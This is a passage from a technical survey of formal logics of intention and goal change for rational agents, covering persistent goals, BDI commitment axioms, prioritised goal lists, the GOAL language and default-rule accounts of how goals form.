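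The agent may now also drop the goal once it believes that q is false. The reason, q, is written in the same language as the goal, so it can be about anything that language can express, including another of the agent's goals or someone else's wishes.

Suppose a dispatcher wants a parcel delivered to a locked room, and a robot needs a key to get in. Write w for "the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered", d for "the parcel is delivered" and k for "the robot has the key". The robot has two goals:

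P-R-GOAL(d, w) and P-R-GOAL(k, GOAL(LATER d)).

The AI system has the goal of delivering the parcel because the dispatcher wants it delivered, and because it has that goal, it also has the goal of getting the key. While it is going to fetch the key, the dispatcher cancels the order.

| Stage | What the robot now believes | Delivery goal | Key goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | The dispatcher wants the delivery | Held | Held |
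| The dispatcher cancels | The dispatcher no longer wants it | The robot may drop it, and does | Held |
| The robot takes stock | It no longer has the goal of delivering | Gone | The robot may drop it, and does |

If getting the key had been a plain persistent goal, the robot would have had to go on to the porter's desk, because the key was still there and the robot still didn't have it.

The formula permits the robot to drop a goal whose reason has lapsed, but does not require it to. The other two grounds for dropping a goal remove it automatically. If the robot believes that it has the key, or that it never will, its beliefs rule out every world in which it lacks the key now and gets it later. Learning that the dispatcher has changed her mind rules out none of those worlds, so a designer who wants the robot to drop the subgoal must add a rule that it does so when it believes the reason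 has lapsed. Doyle's SEAN would drop the subgoal without such a rule.

The formula also does not require q to be a good, or even relevant, reason for p. The robot could hold its key goal relative to the moon being full. Herzig and Lorini, who write the clause in a more general form, call it an "unspecified side condition". The logic records the belief that would release the agent from its goal, and the designer has to ensure that this matches what made the goal worth having.

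Singh objects that an agent may be unable to drop an intention when it should, even if its reason for the intention is sensible. Joe intends to go to Mars because he wants the history books to mention him as a pioneer. He then finds out what the training involves and no longer wants to go. His reason still holds, and he believes that he could still get to Mars, so the theory does not let him drop the intention. One could reply that his reason should have included the training being bearable, but Joe would then have to list in advance everything that might change his mind.

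Singh considers a more general repair, letting an agent drop an intention whenever pursuing it is no longer worth the effort. He argues that this would make intentions pointless, because an agent that has to work out at every moment what is best for it saves no thought by having formed an intention. He proposes instead that the agent fix a level of commitment when it adopts the intention, equal to the benefit it expects. It reconsiders only after spending well over that amount of effort, or after running out of easy and safe methods. This lets Joe drop his intention, and it implies that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. It also measures every intention on a single scale, which Doyle had tried to avoid.

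### The filling and the pain

Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may be sure that it will hurt. She intends the filling but not the pain. If she intended the pain, on Bratman's account she would look for ways to bring it about, and would try again if the filling did not hurt. A logic of intention should therefore avoid the *side-effect problem* of implying that an agent intends every consequence it foresees.

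Chosen worlds alone do not solve this problem. If the patient believes that a filling always hurts, then every world that fits her beliefs and contains the filling also contains the pain. She is not in pain yet, so the pain is one of her achievement goals under the definitions.

Cohen and Levesque's solution relies on persistence. If the dentist offers an anaesthetic, the patient stops believing that the filling will hurt, and her chosen worlds now include painless ones. She has dropped the "goal" of being in pain without believing that she was in pain or that she never would be. So the pain was never a persistent goal, and she never intended it.

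Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if her beliefs change. They argue that the problem remains if she believes all her life that fillings hurt. Strictly speaking, she may still avoid commitment to the pain, because if she learns that she can never have the filling, she will drop both goals without concluding that she will never be in pain. But the pain is among her goals for as long as the filling is. The definitions distinguish the two only by what she would do in other circumstances, whereas most people would say that she has a different attitude to the pain now.

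The solution fails completely for logically equivalent conditions. Creel's summary of the logic shows that if p and q are equivalent, an agent with a persistent goal that p also has a persistent goal that q.

### Goals that come true by themselves

Singh later found three further problems in the theory. The best known concerns a theorem linking having a persistent goal to its coming true, which Cohen and Levesque regarded as a success. Singh applied it to the unlikely goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Suppose Singh has this persistent goal, is never wrong about whether Kohl is there, and will not come to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. The proof runs as follows.

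1. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody pursues an achievement goal for ever, so Singh will drop it at some point.
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, he must first believe either that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be.
3. The second is excluded, so he believes that Kohl is on the summit.
4. He is never wrong about this, so Kohl is on the summit.

Neither Singh nor Kohl has had to do anything. The proof is valid, but its assumptions are at fault because together they exclude the most common kind of failure, in which someone gives up on a goal that is still possible.

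Creel, Menzel and Ioerger propose repairs for all three problems in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. They distinguish two strengths of intention. An agent *weakly* intends p if it is committed to bringing p about itself, with or without a plan. It *strongly* intends p if it also believes that a particular course of action, which it is about to take, will bring p about. They then assume that agents do not procrastinate for ever, meaning that an agent with a persistent goal eventually forms the strong intention unless it comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. In the resulting theorem, if the agent is right about its plan, the goal comes true because of something the agent does. The designer still has to build an agent for which the assumption is true.

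Singh's second problem is that an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action, it must believe that it has not just done it, and after ringing an alarm once it knows that it has. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend an action for the sake of an outcome, and that the outcome differs each time. A lumberjack intends each stroke to make a deeper cut, and someone who rings the alarm again intends to warn the people who are within earshot now. In their revised definition,

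WEAK-INTEND a = ∃s P-GOAL(DONE(a; s¿)),

where s is an expected outcome and s¿ tests whether it has come about. This has a benefit beyond repeated actions, because the logic now attaches a purpose to each action an agent intends. An agent still cannot intend the same action for exactly the same outcome twice running.

The third problem affects agents with several intentions. Someone who means to buy milk and post a letter may not know which she will finish first. Under the original definition, she must believe, just before she starts, that she is about to carry out the whole sequence of actions, so she must already know how the two errands will fit together. With weak intentions, she can start with partial plans for both. Creel tried the revised theory in a small rule-based agent as a proof of concept.

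Herzig and Lorini also object that the original definition does not require the agent's action to cause the result. If someone wants the sun to be up and knows that he will finish breakfast just before sunrise, he may count as intending the sunrise. They add a condition that the agent believes nobody and nothing else will bring about the result. They also prove that goals persist, rather than putting persistence into the definition. In their logic, an agent keeps an achievement goal through every event that its choices allowed for, so it revises its goals only after a surprise. This removes the need for the clause about q, but it also removes the statement of what the goal depends on. The dispatcher's cancellation becomes one more surprise, and the logic does not determine which goals the agent should drop afterwards.

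### Intention as an attitude of its own

Rao and Georgeff, who co-wrote the survey *Formal Methods in DAI*, gave intention its own operator, INTEND, with its own set of possible worlds. They followed Bratman, who had argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Their logic became the standard one for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

Rao and Georgeff model each possible world as a tree instead of a line. The branches within a tree are the courses of action open to the agent, and the agent considers several trees possible because it does not know everything about its situation. In a decision tree, the choice between branches would be a decision node, and the uncertainty about which tree is the actual one would be a chance node. A condition is *optional* if it holds on at least one branch from the present moment, and *inevitable* if it holds on all of them.

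An agent typically forms a goal world by removing the futures it does not want from a belief world. It then forms an intention world by committing to a course of action, which removes more futures from the goal world. Rao and Georgeff require every belief world to have at least one goal world inside it, so that the agent believes it could achieve its goals. But they also allow goal worlds that lie inside no belief world.

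The extra worlds solve the dentist problem. The patient has one goal world in which she has the filling and it hurts, as she believes it will, and another in which she has it without pain. The filling is her goal because it occurs in both worlds, and the pain is not because it occurs in only one. This works however firmly she believes that fillings hurt, and the same method keeps the roundness of the earth out of her goals. However, it does not explain why pain is not her goal, because the designer has to add the painless world, which she believes to be impossible, and could as easily have left it out. She also still intends every logical consequence of what she intends.

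With intention as a basic notion, the designer can specify separately how long it lasts. Rao and Georgeff define three kinds of agent, using "α U β" to mean that α holds until β does, or for ever if β never does. They start with an agent that intends φ to come true whatever happens, written INTEND(inevitable F φ) and abbreviated here to I. The three axioms are:

- Blind commitment: I → inevitable(I U BEL φ)
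- Single-minded commitment: I → inevitable(I U (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(optional F φ)))
- Open-minded commitment: I → inevitable(I U (BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(optional F φ)))

A blind agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention once it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may drop it once it no longer has the goal.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
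|---|---|---|---|
| It believes that it has the key | May stop | May stop | May stop |
| It learns that the only key has been destroyed | Continues | May stop | May stop |
| It gives up the goal, though the key is still there | Continues | Continues | May stop |

The open-minded robot may stop in the second case because an agent must believe its goals are achievable, so it loses the goal when it loses that belief. Designers can also mix the strategies. An agent could be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so that it can change its aims without constantly reconsidering how to achieve them. Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's plain persistent goal to single-minded commitment and their relativised goal to open-minded commitment, in each case for an agent whose beliefs are true. The second match is incomplete because the axiom for open-minded commitment makes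 the agent keep its intention while it has the goal, but contains no q to represent what the goal itself depends on. Unlike later logics of prioritised goals, neither theory lets an agent rank its goals.

Rao and Georgeff's first theorem about these agents has the same weakness that Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's. Rao and Georgeff assume that every intention eventually ends, and a blind agent can end one only by believing that it has succeeded. So a blind agent always comes to believe it has succeeded, whether or not it does anything. They acknowledge that the proof does not use their axiom connecting intention to action, by which an agent attempts any basic action it intends to do now.

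They therefore prove a second theorem, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has achieved its goal if it performs only actions it intends and does not lose its beliefs about success while performing them. The agent can also apply the theorem to itself, which solves a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed in 1982. In the puzzle, a hero intends to rescue Little Nell from the railway track, infers from his intention that she will be safe, and drops the intention because she no longer needs rescuing. A hero who knows the theorem can see that her safety depends on his continuing to act on the intention.

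### Believing that one has the goal

The robot's key goal fell only because the robot noticed that it had given up the delivery. An agent that holds one goal because of another has to be right about which goals it has. Rao and Georgeff secure part of this with *introspection axioms*:

INTEND φ → BEL(INTEND φ)

GOAL φ → BEL(GOAL φ)

INTEND φ → GOAL(INTEND φ).

By the first two, an agent that has an intention or a goal believes that it has it. The robot must also notice when a goal is missing, which requires the principle that an agent without a goal believes that it does not have it: ¬GOAL φ → BEL(¬GOAL φ). Herzig and Lorini include this principle for choices. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could strengthen their axioms to run in both directions, and the stronger version, together with their axioms for belief, implies this principle.

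In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent can be mistaken about its own commitments. Creel assumes that the agent knows its achievement goals. But a persistent goal also requires that the agent will not give up too early, and the agent may be wrong about its future behaviour. Someone can sincerely believe that she is committed to learning the piano and stop after a month.

The introspection axioms assume that the part of the agent that forms beliefs has access to all of the agent's goals. A program that keeps its goals in a list can come close to this by reading the list. But logical omniscience extends the axioms to every consequence of the goals on the list, so the agent must believe that it has goals too complicated for it ever to have considered. If it believes that it has a goal, it must also believe that it believes this, and so on without end. Neither people nor programs with finite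 memory fully meet these requirements.

The third axiom is also questionable as a description of people. A smoker may intend to light a cigarette and wish he did not intend to. Rao and Georgeff's agents can *desire* not to have an intention, because desires may conflict. But the axiom requires an agent that intends to smoke to have the goal of intending to smoke. Since its goals must be consistent, it cannot also have the goal of not intending to smoke. The axiom therefore rules out an agent that still has an intention but has resolved to get rid of it. None of the three axioms gives the agent a belief about why it has a goal.

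### Intending one of two equivalent things

All the theories so far identify a condition with the set of worlds in which it holds, so they cannot distinguish between logically equivalent intentions. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that a theory of intention should do so. A logic is *hyperintensional* if it can treat logically equivalent sentences differently. In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, but has a 50 per cent chance of keeping them with it. When he accepts the treatment, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of saving his teeth but does not intend to have a 50 per cent chance of losing them, although he knows that the two go together.

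Ignorance cannot explain such cases, because the patient knows of the equivalence. Khaitovich and Özgün explain them by control. He can raise his chances to 50 per cent, but can do nothing about the risk that remains. They build this into the logic by relating each intention to a *decision problem*, a question about what to do. An agent intends p when two conditions hold:

1. p is true in every world in which the agent's intentions are satisfied.
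2. Bringing p about is at least a partial solution to the decision problem that the agent is working on.

The dental patient is deciding what to do about her tooth. The filling would solve that problem and the pain would not, so she intends only the filling, even if she is certain it will hurt.

An earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein also used decision problems, but represented each one as a way of dividing up the possible worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün show why this is too coarse with the example of a ticket clerk. A customer asks for train (2;13), which the clerk knows means platform 2 at 13:00. He is looking for the ticket with the right code and is not concerned with platforms or times. But the codes divide up the worlds in the same way as the combinations of platform and time, so under the earlier theory he must also intend the platform and the time. Khaitovich and Özgün instead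 treat decision problems as basic objects, which can differ even when they divide the worlds identically.

The resulting logic keeps the principles Khaitovich and Özgün want. Intentions are consistent, and an agent that intends p and intends q also intends both together. An agent also intends a necessary consequence of what it intends if that consequence is a partial solution to its problem. They give a complete set of axioms, from which one can derive everything that the definitions make valid.

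With this logic, a system that reasons about its goals could report that it foresaw an effect without intending it, and point to the problem it was trying to solve. But the designer must specify which sentences count as solutions to which problems, and the logic provides no method for doing so. The logic also distinguishes equivalent sentences only when they contain different basic sentences, so the designer must represent the chance of saving the teeth and the chance of losing them as separate basic sentences from the start.

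Khaitovich and Özgün's language also has no operators for time or change, so it cannot express persistence or the reasons for dropping an intention. It does not yet have a separate operator for belief. Unlike Rao and Georgeff's language, it does not allow one intention inside another, so it cannot describe an agent that intends to keep an intention or to give one up. Khaitovich and Özgün leave nested intentions for future work because it is unclear which decision problems an agent solves by adopting an intention, as opposed to carrying it out.

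## Keeping, dropping and reviving goals in order of priority: Khan and Lespérance

An agent that cannot achieve all its goals together has to choose between them, and it may later want to return to one it set aside. In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (2010), Khan and Lespérance gave the agent a ranked list of goals, some of which may be impossible or conflict with others. The agent works down the list and pursues each goal that is possible and consistent with those it has already chosen. It keeps the others on the list, because a change in the world may make them worth pursuing later.

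### Choosing goals from a ranked list

Khan and Lespérance extend the situation calculus with *paths*, infinite sequences of situations, each reached from the one before by an action that was possible there. A goal is a condition on a whole path. "Get a PhD" holds on a path if the agent gets one at some point, and "always be rich" holds if the agent is rich in every situation on the path.

Each goal has its own priority level, and level 0 is the highest. Let Gₙ be the set of paths on which the goal at level n holds. It may include paths that the agent knows to be impossible, because an agent can want something it knows it cannot have. Let R be the set of paths that are possible as far as the agent knows. The agent chooses its goals by going down the list and narrowing R:

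C₀ = G₀ ∩ R if that set contains a path, and otherwise C₀ = R

Cₙ = Gₙ ∩ Cₙ₋₁ if that set contains a path, and otherwise Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁.

A goal is *active* if the agent can add it and still have a path left. Otherwise it is *inactive*, and the agent skips it. If the list of goals is finite, the agent's *chosen goals* are the conditions that hold on every path left once the agent reaches the end of the list. These are Khan and Lespérance's counterpart to intentions.

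In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants to always be rich, to get a PhD and to always be happy, in that order of priority. It knows that it can achieve each goal by itself, but that getting a PhD would rule out both of the others. It first keeps only the paths on which it is always rich. None of these includes a PhD, so it skips the second goal. It is always happy on some of them, so it keeps the third. Then it goes bankrupt and can no longer always be rich, so it goes through the list again.

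| Level | Goal | Before the bankruptcy | After the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is impossible |
| 1 | Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with level 0 | Active |
| 2 | Always be happy | Active | Inactive, because it conflicts with level 1 |

The agent can take up the PhD without any new reason for wanting one, because the goal was already on its list. Doyle's SEAN returned to buying books in much the same way when it learned that George was away. But the agent also loses its goal of being happy when it goes bankrupt, although happiness is as achievable as before. It could not lose a persistent goal, in Cohen and Levesque's sense, in this way.

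Khan and Lespérance describe the agent as maximising its utility, but this is true only if one higher goal is worth more than any number of lower ones. If the agent had ten more goals ranked below the PhD and incompatible with it, the agent would give up all ten. The theory also does not allow two goals to have equal priority. Khan and Lespérance defend this by pointing to an earlier theory by Shapiro and Brewka, which did allow it. When goals of equal priority conflict, that theory does not determine which one the agent chooses, so the agent may switch between them after an event that affected neither. A strict ranking prevents this, but it would require Doyle's farmer to decide in advance whether fairness outranks promises.

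### Adopting and dropping goals

The agent can change its list with two actions. The action adopt(φ, n) inserts the goal φ at level n and moves the goals previously at level n and below down by one. The action drop(φ) empties every level whose goal implies φ. Both are ordinary actions in the situation calculus, so one can reason about their effects just as one would about the effects of pushing a door. An action needs an object to apply to, so Khan and Lespérance encode each goal as a term, a version of the method of naming sentences.

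All other actions also update the list. When the agent does an action a, it removes from each Gₙ the paths on which it would have done something else next, and it cuts the completed step from the remaining paths. The goal of doing a and then b becomes the goal of doing b. If the agent wanted to visit Rome or Paris and the action made it impossible to visit Rome, it now has the goal of visiting Paris.

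Khan and Lespérance proved several properties of these changes:

- **Consistency.** The agent's chosen goals never contradict each other, and it never chooses a goal that it knows to be impossible.
- **Realism.** Anything the agent knows to be inevitable is among its chosen goals.
- **Adoption.** A new goal becomes active if it is compatible with the chosen goals at higher levels, even if it conflicts with lower ones.
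- **Dropping.** A dropped goal leaves the list unless it has become inevitable. It may remain a chosen goal if it follows from other goals together.
- **Equivalence.** Adopting or dropping either of two logically equivalent goals has the same effect.
- **Persistence.** Suppose the agent has chosen to achieve something and knows that it has not yet done so. It keeps that goal after an action, unless it drops a goal, adopts one at the same or a higher level, or finds that the goal now conflicts with higher ones.

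Because of the realism property, this agent too has the "goal" that the earth is round. Khan and Lespérance therefore define a *primary* chosen goal, which must follow from the goal at a single active level. A dental patient who knows that fillings always hurt can have the filling as a primary goal without having the pain as one, because the set Gₙ for the filling can include painless paths that she knows are impossible. These paths are much like the extra goal worlds that Rao and Georgeff used.

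### Subgoals that depend on a parent

Agents adopt some goals only as a means to others. Under the scheme in Khan and Lespérance's *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, the agent stores a subgoal together with its parent, as one combined goal at a lower level. Suppose the agent who wants to be rich decides to work hard for that purpose, and to be energetic in order to work hard. Its list becomes:

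| Level | Goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always be rich |
| 1 | Get a PhD |
| 2 | Always be happy |
| 3 | Always be rich and work hard |
| 4 | Always be rich, work hard and be energetic |

If the agent drops the goal of working hard, it empties levels 3 and 4, because the goals at both levels imply hard work. It still wants to be rich. If it instead drops the goal of being rich, it empties levels 0, 3 and 4.

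This improves on Cohen and Levesque's theory, in which the robot that gave up its delivery could still keep the goal of getting the key. Here the robot stores "deliver the parcel and get the key", so the key goal disappears with the delivery goal. The robot must still perform an action to drop the delivery goal, because the list can't record the reason for a goal that has no parent. Khan and Lespérance's theory also doesn't require a subgoal to help with its parent. To adopt a subgoal, the agent only has to have the parent goal and not already have the subgoal.

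The scheme fails if someone else delivers the parcel first, because only half of the combined goal is then complete and the robot keeps looking for the key. In *Rational Agents*, a doctoral dissertation that develops the theory further, Khan (2018) suggested requiring that the parent goal not come true before the subgoal. An early delivery would then make the combined goal impossible, and the robot would drop it. Khan thought this could work for goals to achieve something once, but expected it to be much harder for goals about whole courses of events.

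Practical agent languages have had trouble with the opposite case, in which the subgoal fails but the parent goal does not. In Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for soda and finds only water. An agent written in the language AgentSpeak may give up on quenching its thirst, while one written in the language CAN may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. Sardina and Padgham designed a language whose agents drop the goal of buying soda and buy water instead. Khan and Lespérance's agent would also keep the goal of quenching its thirst, because that goal has a separate priority level from the impossible goal of quenching its thirst with soda.

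### Re-optimising or staying with a choice

The agent described so far goes through its whole list of goals after every action. Khan calls this an *optimising* agent and contrasts it with a *committed* one, which has no inactive goals. The committed agent starts with goals that are all possible and compatible. It cannot adopt a goal that conflicts with those it has. It permanently deletes any goal that becomes impossible or starts to conflict with a higher-priority one.

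A committed agent that wanted to be rich and happy could not also have the PhD on its list. After the bankruptcy, it would delete the goal of being rich and keep pursuing happiness. To take up the PhD, it would first have to drop happiness.

Both designs have drawbacks. Khan notes that optimising agents put a lot of effort into recomputing their intentions, and that programmers find their behaviour hard to predict. Committed agents ignore opportunities even when a much more important goal becomes achievable. In Bratman's view of intention, which lies between the two, people normally stay with their plans but sometimes reconsider them. Khan left a theory of when to reconsider for later work.

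### Goals as sentences in a program: GOAL

The programming language GOAL has a much simpler account of goals. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced it in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, because what earlier agent languages called goals were mostly plans, or things to do. A *declarative* goal describes the state the agent wants to reach. A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals, both made up of ordinary sentences without temporal operators. With Bφ for "the agent believes φ" and Gφ for "the agent has the goal φ", goals obey three axioms:

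1. Bφ → ¬Gφ. The agent has no goal that it believes it has already achieved.
2. ¬G(false). No single goal is a contradiction.
3. If ψ follows logically from φ, then ¬Bψ → (Gφ → Gψ). The agent also has as goals the consequences of each goal, except those it believes are already true.

De Boer and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent whose user wants two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Bratman. The agent starts with the single goal of having bought both. The third axiom also gives it a separate goal for each book, and these goals trigger the rules for searching, filling the cart and paying. Once the agent has bought Dennett's book, the first axiom removes the goal of buying it, while the goal of buying Bratman's remains.

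The third axiom covers the consequences of one goal at a time, so an agent with the goals p and q need not have the goal "p and q". The agent can therefore have incompatible goals. Suppose its goals are p and ¬p, and it has no belief about whether p is true. Neither goal is a contradiction by itself, and the agent believes neither, so it satisfies the first two axioms. Deriving G(false) would require combining the two goals, which no axiom allows. The possible-worlds logics of goals, by contrast, rule out such a pair.

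De Boer and colleagues justify allowing inconsistent goals with the example of an agent that wants to be at home and wants to be at the cinema. It can't be in both places at once, but it can go to one and then the other. Khan and Lespérance express these wishes as "be at home at some point" and "be at the cinema at some point", which do not conflict. Because their goals include times, they can require chosen goals to be consistent without excluding such cases. GOAL leaves out the times, so its axioms do not distinguish this pair of goals from a pair that can never both be achieved. The agent has no ranking for choosing between such goals, and by default it keeps each one until it believes it has achieved it. A programmer can override this default with an action for dropping goals.

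### What a consistent agent has to compute

An agent's plans can conflict even when its goals are compatible. Khan illustrates this with four blocks, coloured blue, yellow, green and red, which the agent can stack but not unstack. The agent wants to build two towers of two blocks each. The more important tower has green on top of any block but yellow, and the other has blue on top of any block but red. Stacking green on blue would achieve the first goal, and stacking blue on green would achieve the second. In a typical agent language, the agent may adopt both plans, put blue on green and then be unable to build the more important tower. It could have achieved both goals by putting green on red and blue on yellow.

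Khan and Lespérance point out in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language* that these languages gain efficiency by ignoring the agent's other intentions when selecting a plan. Their alternative, SR-APL (Simple Rational Agent Programming Language), lets an agent adopt a plan only if at least one possible course of events is compatible with both that plan and all the agent's other goals and plans. This would stop the agent from adopting the second of the two clashing plans.

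The check has to allow for incomplete plans. An agent may have decided to build a tower before working out how to build its lower part, so Khan requires only that the plans could succeed with some further actions added. That requirement alone would let the agent put off its plans indefinitely by doing irrelevant things that never made them impossible. Khan therefore gives the agent a separate list of plans in progress and requires every action it chooses to advance or extend that list. He proved that, if nothing outside the agent's control happens, the agent never does anything its intentions rule out.

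To make this manageable, SR-APL drops much of the original theory. Its agents are committed, so they cannot revive dropped goals. They start with a finite number of goals, and each must be to achieve something, which excludes goals like "always be rich". Even so, Khan describes SR-APL as a specification, not a practical, implemented language. To check a plan, a program would have to determine whether any infinite path satisfies every goal and plan together. To imitate the optimising agent, it would have to repeat such checks down the whole list after every action. Khan and Lespérance set tractability aside in 2010. Khan later suggested that limiting the domain to finitely many objects should make the reasoning decidable, meaning that a program could always reach an answer, though not necessarily quickly.

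### Which earlier event explains this action?

A theory that tracks how goals change can also help explain what an agent did. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) combined the theory of prioritised goals with a definition of cause. Given a record of actions, the *direct cause* of an effect is the action that made it true, provided the effect then stayed true until the end of the record. An earlier action is an *indirect cause* if it made a later cause possible or supplied a condition that the later cause needed.

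Other researchers have continued to work on causation in the situation calculus. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) covers actions whose outcomes are not fixed. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) covers quantities that change continuously, such as a room's temperature after someone adjusts the thermostat. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) gives a rival definition based on what would have happened otherwise, but this definition does not yet cover agents' knowledge.

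Khan's example is a rescue drone that has to reach a destination by way of either A or B, and would like to go by way of A. The record contains seven actions:

1. The drone takes off.
2. A controller warns it of a thunderstorm at A.
3. The controller asks it to visit B.
4. The controller gives a second drone the same warning.
5. The controller sends a request to the second drone.
6. The first drone flies to B.
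7. It flies on to the destination.

The direct cause of the drone's visit to B is its flight there, which explains very little. Taking off is an indirect cause, because the drone had to be in the air before it could fly to B. The request is not a cause under these definitions. An agent's goals don't affect which actions are possible in this theory, so the drone could have flown to B without the request.

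Khan therefore adds a second way to explain an effect. If an action explains the effect, and the agent acted on an intention, then whatever caused the intention also explains the effect. The drone flew to B because it intended to visit B, and Khan identifies the controller's request as the cause of that intention. One could then perhaps trace the request to an earlier commitment to safety.

A separate intention-recognition system, which Khan treats as a black box, infers the intention from the flight. In the example, he adds the premise that the drone flew to B because it intended to visit B. This inference is the hardest part of the explanation, because an agent may have several intentions that would each account for what it did.

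The other step also has a problem. The drone's most important goal is to reach the destination, and after the warning it knows that it can get there only via B. In this theory, an agent intends everything that follows from its chosen goals and its knowledge, so the drone already intends to visit B before the request arrives. By Khan's definition, the direct cause of the intention is therefore the warning, not the request. Someone who asked why the drone went to B would probably want to hear about both. To give that answer, the system would have to distinguish a goal that someone gave the drone from one that merely follows from its other goals and knowledge.

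## Where goals come from: motives as default rules

Khan and Lespérance's agent can adopt a goal at any level of its list, but their theory does not explain why it would want that goal. Most planning programs have the same gap. A user or programmer supplies the goal, and the program works out only the subgoals that it needs along the way. Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, try to formalise the earlier step. They divide the route from desire to intention into three stages:

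1. A desire, together with an opportunity that the agent notices, produces a provisional goal.
2. The agent looks for plans that would achieve the goal.
3. It evaluates the plans and, if one is good enough, forms the intention to carry it out.

Wassel and Thomason's paper is mainly about the first stage. They derive the goal in logic, whereas earlier systems handled this stage in program code, for instance by keeping a number for each motivation and activating a goal when the number passed a threshold.

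### Reasons as default rules

A default rule is one whose conclusion holds unless something stronger stands against it. The philosopher John Horty argued in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and in a 2012 book with the same title, that reasons work in this way. Thomason's review of the book explains that a reason, for Horty, is the premise of a default rule that the agent uses. That Nixon was a Quaker is a reason to believe that he was a pacifist, and that he was a Republican is a reason to believe that he was not. (Doyle had used "reason" for the record of an inference, not for its premise.)

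Wassel and Thomason apply this account to motives, which they write as φ ⇝ ψ, meaning that φ makes ψ desirable. For example, being hungry makes it desirable to eat soon. We expect a hungry person to eat if there is food and no motive against eating, but a desire to lose weight may override the hunger.

The agent and its circumstances together form a default theory ⟨W, D, ≺⟩. W is a set of facts, D is a set of default rules, and ≺ ranks the rules by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked. An *extension* of the theory is a set of conclusions that the agent could reasonably reach. Roughly, one builds it by starting with the facts and applying rules until no further rule applies. A rule applies if its premise is already in the set, its conclusion would not contradict the set, and no higher-priority rule opposes it.

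Suppose a man is lying in bed in the morning. Ambition gives him the rule morning ⇝ get up, and laziness gives him morning ⇝ stay in bed. The facts are that it is morning and that he cannot do both. If ambition has priority, there is one extension, in which he gets up. If neither has priority, applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which he gets up and one in which he stays in bed. The logic does not determine which he should choose.

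Logicians handle multiple extensions in two standard ways. A credulous reasoner picks one, perhaps arbitrarily, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only what they all share. In his review, Thomason doubts that either would suit an agent choosing between plans. Some plans are clearly better than others, so an arbitrary choice would be foolish, and the steps that several plans share may not form a plan.

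The ranking has to represent the strength of an emotion, the value of an outcome and the risk, among other things. Wassel and Thomason suspect that a single ordering oversimplifies this, and suggest that Horty's *variable priority* theories may help. In these theories, default rules can also support conclusions about which rules have priority, so the agent can have reasons for its ranking. Such a conclusion is close to a preference about preferences.

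### The robot beside the charger

Suppose a robot adopts the goal of recharging whenever its battery falls below 50 per cent. It is now at 90 per cent, has nothing important to do and is standing near a charging station. It would be sensible to recharge, but the threshold gives the robot no reason to. Wassel and Thomason replace the threshold with a default rule:

CAPACITY(s) < 100 ⇝ ∃s′[NEAR-FUT(s′, s) ∧ CAPACITY(s′) > CAPACITY(s)].

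In words, if the battery is not full in situation s, it is desirable that there be a situation s′ in the near future in which it is fuller. The priority of this rule rises as the battery runs down. With a parcel delivery of middling priority as the competing goal, the two designs would behave as follows:

| Battery | Other business | Threshold of 50 per cent | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | None | No goal of recharging | Recharges |
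| 90 per cent | A parcel to deliver | No goal of recharging | Delivers the parcel |
| 20 per cent | A parcel to deliver | Proposes recharging | Recharges before delivering |

Raising the threshold to 100 per cent would also make the idle robot recharge. But the robot would then propose recharging almost all the time, and would need a way to compare this goal with its others. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the priorities. In a fixed ranking, a rule's priority cannot depend on the battery level, so the designer would have to write separate rules for different levels or use variable priorities.

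Default rules have a clearer advantage for desires that do not concern a quantity. One of Wassel and Thomason's examples is the desire to take a bus or a train to Chicago when no planes are flying there. This desire includes a condition and a choice between alternatives, which a numerical threshold does not naturally express.

### The forgotten toothpaste

In Wassel and Thomason's main example, a traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. Later, on his way to an appointment, he passes a drugstore and decides on the spot to buy some. They reconstruct his reasoning like this:

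1. The traveller has a standing desire to brush his teeth. At bedtime, if he has not brushed them that evening, it is desirable that he do so soon.
2. He knows that brushing requires toothpaste. A *metarule*, which derives default rules from other default rules, turns the desire for an action into a desire for the resources it requires. If φ makes it desirable to do a soon, and a requires r, then φ also makes it desirable to have r soon, with the same priority.
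3. When he notices that the toothpaste is missing, he forms the provisional goal of getting some.
4. He considers buying it at a drugstore, but he does not know where one is and has no time to find out. The planning process stops and records this missing knowledge as an obstacle.
5. The obstacle produces a new desire, to know where a drugstore is.
6. Seeing the drugstore satisfies that desire. He returns to the failed plan, completes it and buys the toothpaste.

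Ordinary subgoals would not be enough here, because in a standard BDI agent subgoals become intentions only as part of a complete plan, and the traveller never had one. Such an agent could walk past the drugstore without recognising an opportunity, since it would have no remaining goal involving drugstores.

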